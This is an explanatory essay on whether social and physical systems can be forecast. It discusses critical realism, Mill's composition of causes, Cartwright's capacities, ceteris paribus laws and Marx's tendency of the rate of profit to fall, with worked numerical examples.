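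His main example compares the present with the years from 1870 to 1914. He argues that in both periods the world economy was highly integrated, and inequality and nationalism were growing. He also likens the euro to the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold until 1914. But he thinks surface similarities often mislead politicians, so he looks for shared underlying mechanisms, such as uneven growth, the concentration of wealth and the tendency of finance to produce booms and busts.

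Patomäki uses this comparison to build three groups of scenarios, which can overlap. In the first, the great powers compete in ways that resemble the approach to the First World War. In the second, limited-scale wars and economic crises help bring about democratic global institutions that manage the world economy. The third explores what nuclear or climate catastrophes might change.

He wants researchers to revise the probabilities of scenarios as events unfold, with Bayes' theorem as a guide. For a scenario A and a new piece of evidence E, the theorem says:

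odds of A after E = odds of A before E × P(E | A) / P(E | not A)

Suppose someone starts by giving A a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3). If E is one and a half times as likely when A is true as when it is false, observing E makes the odds even and raises the chance to 50%. Patomäki does not usually have numbers like these, and says that researchers can use the theorem metaphorically when they can only rank possibilities. He judged that Barack Obama's election and the financial crisis of 2008–9 had slightly raised the likelihood of the first group of scenarios, because he thought Obama had not changed much and governments had responded to the crisis separately instead of building better common institutions.

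This judgement depends on how much less likely such a response would have been in the second group of scenarios, which is hard to say because those scenarios also include crises before reform. A crisis that governments handle badly might fit the second group nearly as well as the first, in which case it should hardly change the odds. Patomäki says that his claim about a growing danger of global military catastrophe would need to be more precise if it were read as a prediction. Precise claims are easier to refute, and he values this because he thinks partisans use all kinds of means to protect their positions from refutation.

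Forecasts also change what people do. If a radio station forecasts a long queue on the bridge at five o'clock, enough drivers may go another way that no queue forms. Patomäki notes that ecological warnings have led governments to set up environment ministries and sign treaties, and that forecasters often want their forecasts to have such effects. To judge such a warning, one has to ask what would have happened without it.

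Stating the forecast conditionally only partly helps. "If nobody changes route, there will be a queue" remains untested when people do change route. Likewise, a council that rejects the outer site because of the planner's forecast will never find out whether it was right.

### Fleetwood's reply

Fleetwood thinks it is confused to call systems partly closed, because he uses "open" to describe patterns of events, not systems. The chaotic workplace that Karlsson imagines is only one sort of open system. Real workplaces have demi-regularities, which are enough for people to get their work done. So he sees no contradiction in saying that social systems are always open and that social life is possible.

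Fleetwood answers Andrew Brown, another critic, in a similar way. Brown argued that capitalism can persist only if enough firms make a profit, and that this is a strict regularity. Fleetwood replies that this claim is very different from writing the survival of capitalism as a mathematical function of the number of profitable firms and a few other variables. He is right, and Brown's regularity would be of little use to a forecaster anyway, because it gives only a condition that must hold if capitalism survives and leaves open whether capitalism will survive.

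Fleetwood allows "restricted" closure. A regularity that lasts for one year, or exists only in Britain, is still a full regularity within those limits. He objects to "partial" closure because he cannot see how many exceptions a regularity may have before it stops being one. This is a reasonable objection, but he faces a similar problem in separating patterns that hold "on average" from those that hold only "sometimes", since a bus that is late one day in ten could be an example of either.

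Much of this dispute is about words. Suppose the 8.15 bus was on time on 90% of days last year. Karlsson would call the service partly closed. Fleetwood would call it closed if the proportion was steady and open if it varied. They could agree on every fact about the buses, and a passenger could not tell from either label whether the proportion will still be 90% next month.

A disagreement about chance is more than verbal. Fleetwood holds that probability distributions are something economists construct, and that the social world contains nothing like a die that could generate them. Næss replies that demi-regularities represent probability distributions that exist in the real world. If Næss is right, the passenger may be able to treat 90% as the real chance that tomorrow's bus will be on time. If Fleetwood is right, the figure may only summarise what happened last year. (Næss also mentions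 that some of his wording on this came from a comment Bhaskar made on one of his drafts, so Fleetwood's view can hardly be *the* critical realist one. That is a point about who speaks for the school.)

Fleetwood and Næss are closer on what a forecaster needs, which is knowledge of mechanisms. Fleetwood describes an economist whose equation fits the data from 2005 to 2010, stops fitting when she adds data up to 2014, and fits again when she includes another variable. He says she has found two different systems, each closed for its own period, and asks what use it is to know about a past regularity without knowing whether it will continue. He thinks the past record cannot show whether it will, but that someone who understands the mechanisms is "not entirely ignorant". Næss's case for forecasting also rests on knowing the mechanism behind a correlation. Fleetwood expects this knowledge to be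 hard to get, while Næss thinks planners already have enough of it to be useful.

*Do Realists Predict?* (2023) sides with Næss, arguing that critical realists have no special problem with predicting events and only give prediction a lower status than positivists do. This may well be true, but a philosophical argument can only show that critical realists are allowed to make forecasts, not that the forecasts are any good.

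A record of forecasts could settle whether more closed systems are easier to predict. Researchers would first rate how open each system was, using what they knew about outside interference and internal change. They would have to do this before making any forecasts, since otherwise they might call a system "mostly closed" just because a forecast about it had succeeded. They would then write down a probability for each forecast and compare it with what happened. One common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A planner who gives an 80% chance that households at a new outer estate will travel at least 20% further than those at an inner one scores 0.04 if they do and 0.64 if they don't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

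If Næss is right, forecasts about less open systems should be clearly more accurate than forecasts about more open ones, and those that draw on a mechanism should beat a simple projection of past figures. If neither were true, calling a system "partly closed" would only describe its past. The researchers would also have to report every forecast they made, since any method can look good if they report only its successes.

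## Mill, Cartwright and tendencies that combine

Næss's planner could rank two building sites without knowing everything that affects travel, because she had an estimate of what location adds. John Stuart Mill had a general account of when such reasoning works. In *A System of Logic* (1843), long before Bhaskar, he held that scientists should state causal laws as tendencies, since other causes can always counteract them. But he also thought that many causes keep making their separate contributions when they act together, so someone who knows those contributions can add them up and predict the result.

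Mill disliked the saying that every rule has exceptions. He thought the real law was that heavy bodies tend to fall, and a balloon held up by the air is no exception because it tends to fall too. The air also slows a falling stone a little. Gravity and the air act on both, but the air's effect is the stronger one only on the balloon.

### Forces that add

Mill imagined applying a one-ton upward force to a three-ton weight. The weight does not move, but a scale underneath would read two tons instead of three.

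Suppose a crate weighs 3,000 newtons. A winch that pulls it upwards with 1,000 newtons does not move it, and neither does a second winch that pulls with 2,300 newtons. A person who knew only the regularity "whenever a winch runs, the crate stays put" would have no reason to expect anything else when both run. A person who knows the forces can add them:

1,000 + 2,300 − 3,000 = 300 newtons upwards

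The crate's mass is 3,000/9.8, or about 306 kilograms, so it will accelerate at 300/306, or about 0.98 m/s². After two seconds it will have risen ½ × 0.98 × 2², or about 2 metres. She can work this out even if nobody has ever used both winches at once.

Her answer is a conditional forecast, which holds if the winches pull with those forces and nothing else pulls. If both run off one small generator, starting the second may weaken the first. Adding the forces would still be right, but she would have used a wrong figure.

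Mill called this kind of combination the Composition of Causes. The separate effects need not add like ordinary numbers. Mill's example in *Of the Composition of Causes* is a body that one force drives north and another east. If the forces would separately carry it 3 metres north and 4 metres east, together they carry it √(3² + 4²), or 5 metres, from where it started.

### Causes that do not add

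Mill thought chemistry was different. Water behaves very differently from hydrogen and oxygen, and he believed nobody could have deduced its properties without combining the two gases and observing the result. He noticed one exception, weight, since 2 grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen make 18 grams of water. So the same two causes can add up in one respect and not in others.

Drugs can behave in a similar way. Doctors used to prescribe terfenadine for hay fever and ketoconazole for fungal infections, and most patients could take either one alone safely. Some who took both developed dangerous heart rhythms, and a few died. Ketoconazole blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down terfenadine, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. Nobody could have predicted this just from knowing that one drug relieves sneezing and the other kills fungus.

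If one cause changes some quantity by *a* and another changes it by *b*, their joint effect is

a + b + i

where *i* is the interaction between them. For the winches *i* is zero, so testing each one separately is enough. To find *i* for two drugs, researchers normally have to give people both. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so they cannot try everything.

Mill probably made the contrast too sharp, though. Once pharmacologists knew about the enzyme, they could warn patients about other drugs that it breaks down, without waiting for someone to take each one with ketoconazole. Chemists can now calculate some properties of water from the physics of electrons and nuclei. Causes that do not simply add may still combine predictably if somebody can find the rule.

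Mill also saw that the additive case is often harder to investigate. A new substance is easy to notice, but someone looking at a stationary crate cannot tell how many forces are pulling on it.

### Tides, weather and society

Even when causes add, a forecaster has to know what they are and how strong they are. Mill ranked sciences by how nearly they meet this condition. Astronomers, he thought, knew all the causes that affect the planets' motions, including the small ones. Students of the weather knew that it depended on heat, evaporation and the behaviour of gases, but could not observe enough of the details to predict it. (Meteorologists have since become much better at this, largely by measuring more and calculating faster, which suggests that Mill was right about what they lacked.)

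Mill placed tides in between. The sun and moon cause most of the rise and fall, and their pull can be calculated. The wind, the shape of the seabed and the nearby shores cause the rest, and are harder to measure. Mill concluded that tidal predictions would be roughly right, and useful as long as people allowed for the error. If a harbourmaster calculates a high tide of 5 metres, and her records show that local conditions rarely change it by more than 0.4 metres, she can let in a ship that needs 4.5 metres with little risk.

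Mill thought that a science of human nature could be like the science of tides, where the moon is the main cause. What one person does depends on everything that has ever happened to her, but what a large population does often depends mainly on causes that affect everybody. Mill also mentions quinine and lime juice, remedies so powerful that they usually helped whatever else was going on in the patient. These cases resemble Lawson's rush-hour traffic, where one mechanism dominates the others.

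Mill was more pessimistic about society as a whole. He claimed that the joint effect of social causes is exactly the sum of their separate effects, but that people cannot add them all up. Mathematicians could not calculate with complete precision how three bodies move when they attract one another, and far more influences act on a society. So he said that sociology, when it reasons from the laws of human nature, could be a science "only of tendencies". He also wanted sociologists to check their reasoning against history and observation, since he thought neither reasoning nor observation was worth much alone in complicated cases.

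The claim that social effects add up exactly is doubtful, and Mill seems to undermine it himself. He says that every part of a society influences every other part, so a cause may not have the same tendency in every nation. A new railway, for example, may bring business to a town with a good harbour and take it away from a town without one. In that case, the railway has no fixed contribution that can be added to those of other causes.

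Mill thought knowledge could be too weak for prediction and still be "most valuable for guidance". In his view, politicians could encourage conditions whose tendencies are good and remove those whose tendencies are bad, without foreseeing the total result. This is right when causes add. If a factory puts 2 tonnes of waste into a lake each year, a council can tell that closing it will leave the lake with 2 tonnes less waste entering each year than otherwise would, even if it doesn't know how much comes from other sources.

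This adds a step missing from Lawson's advice about financial crises. If effects add and changing one cause leaves the others unchanged, a claim about a tendency does support a forecast of the difference a policy will make. But a limit on bank lending may also change the other causes. Where causes interact, knowing a tendency may not be enough to predict even the direction of the difference. A doctor who knows only that terfenadine tends to relieve hay fever does not know enough to decide whether a patient on ketoconazole should take it.

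### Capacities and nomological machines

Nancy Cartwright's capacities are close to Mill's tendencies, but she says more about why scientists can calculate with some and not others. In *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Cartwright (1999) uses her own irritability as an example of an everyday capacity. Her children and colleagues have seen it many times, but nobody can identify it apart from those displays, and nobody has a formula for it or a rule for how it interacts with her husband's inaccuracy.

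Electric charge is different in all these ways. Physicists can tell that a body is charged without first seeing it attract or repel anything. They know exactly how strong the force between two charges is, and they can combine it with gravity and other forces by vector addition, the method that gave 5 metres above.

How capacities combine depends on their kind and on how the parts are arranged. Two 6-ohm resistors connected in series across a 12-volt supply have a total resistance of 12 ohms, and 1 amp flows. If they are connected in parallel, their total resistance is 3 ohms, and 4 amps flow. The resistors are the same in both circuits, so predicting the current requires knowing the wiring as well as the parts.

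Cartwright describes another rule from economics, for supply and demand. Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds bakers will sell 30*p* loaves a day and customers will buy 100 − 20*p*. If the market is in equilibrium, both must be true, which happens only at £2, when 60 loaves are sold. Supply and demand never operate alone, so it is difficult for an economist to work out the two equations from only the price and the sales. Cartwright says economists usually have to test such theories indirectly, with much less clear results than physicists get.

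Cartwright thinks that regularities come from what she calls nomological machines ("nomological" means "to do with laws"). These are fairly fixed arrangements of parts with stable capacities, and in a stable enough environment they behave regularly each time they run. Examples are a battery with an intact casing and the tall glass tube in which a leaf falls as fast as a coin.

Cartwright treats the sun and a planet as a natural "nomological machine", an arrangement of parts whose capacities produce regular behaviour. The sun pulls the planet with a force of GMm/r², where *M* and *m* are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. If nothing else pulls on the planet, it moves in an ellipse. Other planets do pull on it, so astronomers add their forces and calculate a slightly different orbit. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers suspected that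 another body was pulling on it and found Neptune. Many philosophers take this as evidence that the law of gravity is universal. Cartwright holds that the astronomers had the right capacities but had left a part out of their description of the machine.

On this view, people can predict events outside the laboratory where engineers have built a machine or nature has provided one, but only while the machine remains shielded. Cartwright, in *Introduction*, adds that scientists have evidence for the rules of combination only in cases where their theory can describe everything that happens. In other cases there may be no rule.

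### The banknote in the square

In 1933, the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath remarked that a physicist would predict less well than a psychologist if asked where in St Stephen's Square a thousand-dollar bill carried off by the wind would land. The psychologist could at least predict the result of a conditioning experiment. Cartwright (1994) uses this example in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* to ask how far the laws of mechanics reach. A physicist can calculate the pull of gravity on the note, but has no model of the other influences on it.

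Most physicists would say that the wind also exerts a force, which is just very hard to work out. Cartwright calls this faith. She thinks the successes of mechanics show that it is true of the situations it can model, not that it covers every motion. An expert in fluid dynamics might do better if someone could say whether the note was folded or flat, crisp or crumpled, but Cartwright doubts that the expert would have enough of the right questions to ask in every case. Aeroplanes are easier because engineers build them to fit models they already know will work.

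In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, an interviewer objects to Cartwright that laws may hold even where nobody can model them. Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* also defends fundamental laws that all physical events obey. Wind tunnels seem to support these critics. An engineer can fix a flat sheet to a balance, blow air at it and measure the force in newtons, just as with a winch. It would be odd if the wind stopped exerting a force when the sheet blew away. Cartwright answers in her *Introduction* that our best science is patchy, and that without independent grounds for believing in universal laws, it is wiser to bet that the world is patchy too.

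The dispute makes little difference to forecasting today, because on either view nobody can predict where the banknote will land. It matters more for research. If the wind acts by forces too complicated to calculate, better instruments and computers should keep improving the forecast, as they have for the weather. If Cartwright is right, scientists may reach a point where there are no more rules to find.

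Cartwright and Bhaskar both think that experimenters produce regularities by keeping other causes out, and that the findings apply elsewhere as claims about tendencies. Both also ask what the world must be like for some successful practice to be possible, but Bhaskar starts from experiments and Cartwright from planning, prediction and control. She knows that she can drop a pound coin from an upstairs window into her daughter's hands, but probably not a paper tissue. So she takes it for granted that people make some reliable forecasts in ordinary, unshielded places, and her philosophy has to allow for that.

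Bhaskar and Cartwright also differ about how far laws extend. Bhaskar thinks that a law still applies outside the laboratory wherever its mechanism is at work. Cartwright thinks that scientists have to find out how widely each capacity operates, because some are very stable and others work only in a narrow range of conditions. The contrast isn't complete. According to Spurrett (2000), in *Bhaskar on Open and Closed Systems*, Bhaskar's argument would also mean rejecting the idea that physical causes fully account for every physical event. For example, if a passer-by chases and catches the banknote, her decision might be a cause that physics does not cover.

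### Bhaskar's objection to Mill

Bhaskar thought that Mill had not fully accepted his own idea. He argued that Mill treated a tendency as if its effect always occurred, but combined with the effects of other causes.

Some of Mill's remarks invite an actualist reading, in Bhaskar's sense. He says that when two equal forces pull a body east and west, the result is the same as if it had gone west and come back, and that each force has had its full effect. But the body stays at rest, so neither motion took place. If Mill thought a tendency was real only because the motion somehow took place, he was an actualist.

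A kinder reading is available. Mill says that people who want to calculate the result may treat the causes *as if* each produced its own effect. His evidence that the one-ton force is at work is that the scale reads a ton less. So the effect that always occurs is a push, which the scale detects, and the weight need not move at all. That is close to Fleetwood, who compares a tendency to a force. Cartwright agrees with Mill here. She writes that a force "tries" to accelerate a body by actually producing its own component of the acceleration. (In her earlier work she had said that component forces exist only as a metaphor.)

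Bhaskar's objection is stronger outside mechanics. Suppose a bribe tempts an official, but she refuses it. The temptation is real, but she does exactly what she would have done without it, and nothing in her conduct corresponds to the lower reading on the scale. Cartwright allows for this when she says that what counts as "trying" varies from one kind of cause to another. Mill seems to be right about forces, but wrong if he thought that every tendency makes a contribution that could in principle be added to others.

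### Weaker than necessity, stronger than possibility

A dropped china cup could conceivably evaporate before it hits the floor, and it does not have to break, but it tends to break. In *What Tends to Be*, Anjum and Mumford (2018) argue that "tends to" expresses a relation of its own, weaker than necessity and stronger than mere possibility, that cannot be defined in terms of the other two.

Part of their argument is that if one thing necessitates another, it should still do so whatever else is the case. A triangle has three sides even if someone paints it red. But a match that would light when struck will not light if it is wet, so striking it does not necessitate the flame, even when the match does light. Psillos and Ioannidis, reviewing *What Tends to Be*, reply that the sufficient cause is the whole set of conditions, including a dry match and enough oxygen. Wetting the match changes that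 set, so the example doesn't show that the full set could fail to produce the flame.

This reply seems right, but Anjum and Mumford also make the more radical claim that a cause may fail to produce its effect even when all the conditions are right and nothing interferes. On their view, two identical cups could fall in identical ways and only one break. By contrast, *Dispositional Modality Vis-à-Vis Conditional Necessity* (2016) starts from the view that things with a disposition must display it in the right circumstances.

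Psillos and Ioannidis object that the radical claim leaves it mysterious why a cause succeeds when it does. The claim would also allow a body with no net force on it to stop moving for no reason, which would break the law of inertia. They add that, if the claim were true, everyone would have to make predictions "with fingers crossed". Radioactive decay gives physicists a reason to think that some events happen without a sufficient cause. There seems to be no similar reason to think this about cups or crates, since an unnoticed interference is a much more likely explanation when one behaves unexpectedly.

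### From tendencies to probabilities

Anjum and Mumford deny that a tendency, described as "weaker than necessity, stronger than possibility", is a probability between 0 and 1, because a cause can be stronger than it needs to be. If a stone is just heavy enough to break a window, a stone twice as heavy has a stronger tendency to break it. There is no limit to how strong a tendency can be, so a probability, which cannot be greater than 1, cannot measure its strength.

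A forecaster can still get a probability from a tendency if she knows enough about the other causes. Suppose the weights of crates arriving at a dock follow a bell curve with an average of 3,000 newtons and a standard deviation of 200. A winch that pulls with *s* newtons lifts any crate that weighs less than *s*, so its chance of lifting a crate is the share of crates lighter than that. The last column of the table shows the chances if the average rises to 3,400 newtons.

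| Pull of the winch | Chance of lifting a crate, average 3,000 N | Chance of lifting a crate, average 3,400 N |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 N | 31% | 0.6% |
| 3,200 N | 84% | 16% |
| 3,400 N | 98% | 50% |
| 3,800 N | over 99.99% | 98% |

A stronger pull always gives a better chance, but the gains shrink as the chance gets close to 100%. A 3,200-newton pull succeeds 84% of the time with one set of crates and 16% with the other, so the probability depends on the crates as well as the winch. A forecaster therefore needs the distribution of weights to stay the same, that is, a system that is closed in Fleetwood's sense, with a stable average. She also needs to know how the dockers choose a winch, because they may send the heaviest crates to the strongest one, much as Maria might drink coffee only when she is exhausted.

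Radioactive decay works differently, because physicists get its probability by counting decays rather than from a spread of outside influences. Psillos and Ioannidis doubt that the idea of a tendency adds anything here, since one would have to say that the nucleus tends both to decay and to stay as it is.

Psillos and Ioannidis think that Anjum and Mumford cannot explain where probabilities come from. If a cause is just strong enough to produce an effect, but the effect may still fail to happen for no reason, nothing determines whether its probability is 10% or 90%. Anjum and Mumford say that a tendency may show up as something happening more often than it would by chance. Psillos and Ioannidis reply that, on this theory, chance alone could produce the extra cases, and a real tendency might produce none. Their objection is much weaker against someone who thinks that tendencies fail only because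 of other causes, since a researcher can then look for the cause that interfered.

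## Whether a tendency claim can be tested

When an expected effect does not appear, a researcher who blames another cause can look for that cause or just assume it was there. Suppose Tom believes that garlic tends to cure colds. His sister eats some and recovers in three days, which he takes as support. His brother eats some and coughs for two weeks, and Tom says that lack of sleep must have offset the garlic's effect. Their neighbour believes that garlic tends to prolong colds, and she says the sister recovered quickly because she slept unusually well. If both can always appeal to an offsetting cause, observing colds cannot show which of them is right.

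Critical realists need an answer to this objection, because they hold that a tendency can be real while its usual effect fails to appear.

### The trouble with vague provisos

*Ceteris Paribus Lost* (Earman, Roberts and Smith, 2002) argues that laws of the form "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs" can't be tested. To test a hypothesis, a scientist has to derive a prediction from it, together with whatever else she knows, even if the prediction is only a probability. Suppose the law is that, other things being equal, people with colds who eat garlic recover within three days. If someone with a cold eats garlic, the scientist can't predict that he will recover within three days, because other things may not be equal. She can't derive a probability either, because the law gives no way to estimate how often they are unequal.

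The scientist could add the assumption that other things are equal in his case. If this means something she can check, such as that he sleeps eight hours a night and doesn't smoke, she can replace the vague clause in the law with those conditions. If she can't check it, she will learn nothing about garlic from a failed prediction.

Earman and his co-authors think that physicists can usually replace the vague clause. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering one end, or has encased it in something rigid, and so on. A physicist can replace this seemingly endless list with the single condition that no outside stresses act on the bar's boundaries. Earman and his co-authors doubt that psychologists or economists can do the same for most of their generalisations.

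Fleetwood denies that a tendency claim contains an "other things being equal" clause, but the argument still applies without one. "Garlic always pushes towards recovery, whatever else is going on" gives even less information about anyone's cold. A tendency claim is safer where someone can detect the push itself. A torsion balance, for example, measures the electrical force between two charged bodies by the twist needed to counter it, so it detects the force even though the bodies stay still. Nobody has such an instrument for garlic, or for most of the mechanisms that social scientists study.

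### Marx's falling rate of profit

Economists have argued for over a century about a tendency claim that Karl Marx made in *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894. Marx divided a firm's capital into *c*, the value of its machines and materials, and *v*, the wages it pays. He called the value that workers add beyond their wages *s*. The rate of profit is then

s / (c + v)

In Marx's example, 100 workers earn £100 a week between them and add £200 of value, so *v* and *s* are both 100. He thought that as capitalism develops, firms use more machinery and materials per worker. The middle column below gives his figures. The last column shows the figures if employers make the same people work 50% longer for the same pay, which doubles *s*.

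| c | Rate of profit if s = 100 | Rate of profit if s = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.7% | 133.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 100% |
| 200 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 300 | 25% | 50% |
| 400 | 20% | 40% |

Marx thought he had proved that the general rate of profit must fall. But industry had grown so much in the previous thirty years that he also had to explain why the rate had not fallen faster. Marx, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, answers that counteracting influences were at work, and concludes that the law "acts only as a tendency". He lists six of these influences:

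- employers make people work longer or harder;
- they push wages below the value of the workers' labour;
- machines and materials get cheaper;
- unemployment lets new industries hire cheap labour instead of buying machines;
- foreign trade makes food and materials cheaper;
- some large enterprises, such as railways, pay their investors only small returns and so stay out of the general average.

The first of these is enough to reverse the fall. If *c* rises from 300 to 400 while *s* doubles, the rate of profit goes up from 25% to 40%.

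A critic can say that Marx's law of the tendency of the rate of profit to fall fits any history. If the rate falls, the law is working, and if it rises, something has offset it. Marx writes that the effects become striking only in certain circumstances and after long periods, but he doesn't say how long.

A further difficulty is that Marx traces several of the counteracting influences to the same development that lowers the rate. Better machinery also makes machines cheaper, and if a mill buys four times as many machines at a quarter of the price, *c* stays the same. Mechanisation therefore pushes the rate of profit both up and down, and the net result depends on the sizes of the two effects. Someone who proposed a law of the rising rate of profit, with its own list of counteracting influences, could account for the same figures.

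Marx did try to show that the offsetting has to run out. In a later chapter of *Capital Vol. III Part III*, he argues that two people working twelve hours a day cannot yield as much surplus as twenty-four people who each do two unpaid hours, even if the two could live on air, because the two can work only 24 hours in all and the twenty-four do 48 unpaid hours. In general, the rate of profit cannot exceed *L*/*c*, where *L* is the most value that a workforce could add, even if employers pay no wages. If 100 workers could add at most £300 a week, the ceiling is 75% when *c* is £400, 20% when *c* is £1,500 and 10% when *c* is £3,000.

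This part of the theory does rule something out, because if *c* keeps growing without limit relative to the workforce, the rate of profit must eventually fall, however hard employers drive their workers. The weak point is that *c* may not keep growing this way, since machines might get cheaper as fast as firms buy more of them.

### Six meanings of "tendency"

Whether Marx's law can be tested against profit figures depends on what "tendency" means. *Laws and Tendencies in Marxist Political Economy* (Fleetwood, 2011) distinguishes six meanings, which the table applies to the rate of profit.

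| Meaning | What it comes to here | Figures that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The rate falls over the long run. | It stays level or rises over a stated period. |
| Cycle | The rate falls and recovers in waves. | It shows no such waves. |
| Loose regularity | On average, the rate falls when *c* rises relative to *v*. | The two show no such link on average. |
| Counterfactual event | The rate would fall if *c* rose and certain other things stayed the same. | Those things stay the same, *c* rises and the rate doesn't fall. |
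| Deliberately vague pattern | The rate falls, more or less. | It depends on what the speaker would accept. |
| Power at work | Something about the way firms compete pushes the rate down. | None, taken alone. |

Only the last is a tendency in Fleetwood's sense. In his view, the rate of profit could be tending to fall even if every published figure showed it rising.

People can easily confuse the different meanings of "tendency." Fleetwood cites Tsaliki and Tsoulfidis, who reported in 1994 that the rate of profit in the advanced capitalist countries had been falling since the late 1960s or early 1970s. Their finding supports a claim about a trend. Anyone who uses it as evidence that a power is at work should also accept that a long rise in the rate would have been evidence against one.

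Fleetwood would investigate a power by talking to people and watching them work. He imagines researchers in a company that has introduced both teamwork and performance-related pay. They find that each pushes weakly towards profit on its own, but that paying people for their individual results undermines the cooperation that teams need. They then study the works council, the treatment of trade unions and the new machinery, and conclude that the company has no tendency to make a profit.

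Fleetwood accepts that an investigator can find a tendency to be absent, whereas Tom would never accept this about garlic. Fleetwood suggests checking what workers say against what managers say, which would expose some mistakes. But he doesn't explain how researchers could weigh a weak tendency in one direction against a weak tendency in the other without looking at the company's profits.

### Okishio's theorem

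In 1961, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio challenged the mechanism behind Marx's law. He pointed out that Marx had ignored whether firms would find the new methods profitable (Nakatani and Hagiwara 1997, *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*). He proved that if the real wage (what workers can buy with their pay) stays the same, any new method that is profitable at current prices will raise the equilibrium rate of profit across the economy.

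A farm that grows corn using only corn and labour illustrates this, with invented numbers. Under the old method, the farmer uses 24 sacks for seed and horse feed, pays 12 workers 4 sacks each, and harvests 120 sacks. Under the new method, she keeps more horses, so she uses 40 sacks for seed and feed but needs only 5 workers for the same harvest.

| | Old method | New method, same pay per worker | New method, same share for workers |
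|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and feed | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Wages | 48 | 20 | 40 |
| Profit | 48 | 60 | 40 |
| Rate of profit | 66.7% | 100% | 50% |

If the farmer still pays 4 sacks a worker, the new method raises her rate of profit, as Okishio proved. Marx assumed instead that *s*/*v* stays the same, which here means that whatever is left after seed and feed is still divided equally between profit and wages. Pay then doubles to 8 sacks a worker, and the rate of profit falls from 66.7% to 50%, as in the first two rows of Marx's figures.

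Marx and Okishio each reasoned correctly from their own assumptions. When each worker produces more, the workers' pay in sacks and their share of the product cannot both stay the same, so "other things being equal" doesn't have a single meaning. In this example, the rate of profit falls below its old level only if pay rises above 6.4 sacks.

The farm also shows why Marx's ceiling on the rate of profit may not matter in practice. The ceiling is the rate farmers would earn if the workers got nothing. It falls from 96/24, or 400%, under the old method to 80/40, or 200%, under the new one, while the actual rate rises. As long as pay stays the same and farmers refuse any method that would lower their rate of profit, the ceiling can never fall below the rate they started with.

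Bowles (1981) proved Okishio's theorem geometrically in *Technical change and the profit rate*, but a proof cannot settle whether real firms choose their methods as the theorem assumes. Anwar Shaikh argued in 1978 that firms try to cut unit costs to undersell their rivals. A bakery might buy an oven that makes each loaf cheaper but costs so much that the bakery's return on capital falls. Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, claims that the theorem fails outside the equilibrium equations Okishio used to prove it.

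Li, Gu and Liang, in *The Empirical Relevance of the Okishio Theorem*, examined data on American companies outside finance from 1947 to 2018. Capital per worker rose steadily, while the rate of profit stayed between about 3% and 8%, drifting down slightly before the 1990s and up slightly afterwards. When they held the real wage constant statistically, they found that a rise in capital per worker raised the rate of profit in the long run.

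This is limited evidence against Marx's mechanism. The paper is a preliminary draft that uses 72 yearly figures from one country, and its authors could only partly rule out that profits were driving investment instead. The real wage also more than doubled rather than staying constant, and they think class struggle decides how workers and owners divide the gains from new methods.

### Finding the push and the obstacle

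The general objection to tendency claims has several answers, which work best together. One is to look for the mechanism where little else can interfere. For instance, laboratory tests have shown that compounds in tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous at a higher rate than usual. This supports the claim that smoking pushes people towards cancer, even though many smokers never develop it, but only if lung cells respond in the body much as they do in a dish.

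Another answer is to say in advance what could interfere with the tendency. Lange (2002) uses the example of the eighteenth-century British navy, in which only aristocrats became commissioned officers, unless someone was an aristocrat's protégé, or committed fraud, or had shown great gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". The list is open-ended, but people who understand it can still tell which exceptions it allows. If a grocer's son became an officer because the admiral liked his singing, that would be a counterexample.

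It also has to be possible to look for the obstacle and not find it. Astronomers looked for Neptune and found it. But when Mercury, like Uranus, strayed from its calculated orbit, Urbain Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

Earman and his colleagues reply that an independent explanation for every exception isn't enough. Many white substances are safe to eat, and chemists have well-supported explanations of why each of the dangerous ones is dangerous, but this is no evidence that white substances are safe, other things being equal.

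A comparison in which only the colour differs is missing. If a cook dyes half a bag of sugar blue with a harmless dye, the blue half is as safe as the white half, so whiteness contributes nothing to its safety. Tom could make the same kind of comparison by choosing at random which of 200 people with colds get garlic. Poor sleepers and smokers should then be about equally common in both groups, so if the groups recovered equally fast, he could no longer blame poor sleep or smoking.

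Random choice doesn't deal with obstacles that the mechanism itself creates. Garlic might fight the infection but also keep people awake, and so have no overall effect on a cold. Tom's claim would then be useless to anyone with a cold, though it might interest a chemist who could remove whatever in it disturbs sleep. Marx's law has this problem, since he thought the same development both lowered the rate of profit and slowed its fall.

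Earman and his co-authors also reply that such tests confirm only precise facts, such as a difference between two groups, and that a vague law adds nothing to those facts. If an oncologist calls it a law that smoking causes cancer, other things being equal, they would treat her claim as shorthand for all the precise information she has.

They may be right about many uses of "other things being equal". But they also say that the oncologist could reject the law while still accepting the correlations, if she came to believe that a common cause explained them. She would then be rejecting the claim that smoking itself contributes to cancer, so this claim goes beyond the correlations. Knowledge of a mechanism can also lead to new predictions, as it did for the pharmacologists who studied terfenadine.

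In *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, Glymour offers a weaker defence, arguing that investigators can verify or refute at least some of these claims "in the limit". Someone who kept collecting evidence would eventually settle on the right answer but might never know that they had, which is little help to anyone who has to act soon.

### Hausman's conditions

Daniel Hausman, an American philosopher of economics, set out four conditions in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992) for treating a generalisation with a vague clause as a law. It must be lawlike, stating a real connection rather than an accident. It must be reliable, meaning that it is right in most cases of some kind after allowing for known interferences. It must be refinable, so that adding explicit qualifications makes it right more often or in more kinds of case. Its failures must also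 be excusable, meaning that people can usually identify what interfered.

"Coffee in the evening keeps people awake" probably meets all four conditions. Caffeine acts on the brain, and the claim is right about most people who seldom drink coffee. Adding "unless they are exhausted" makes it more accurate. If Maria falls asleep anyway, a record of when she got up that morning may show why. The claim about white substances fails the first condition, and Tom has not tried to meet the other three.

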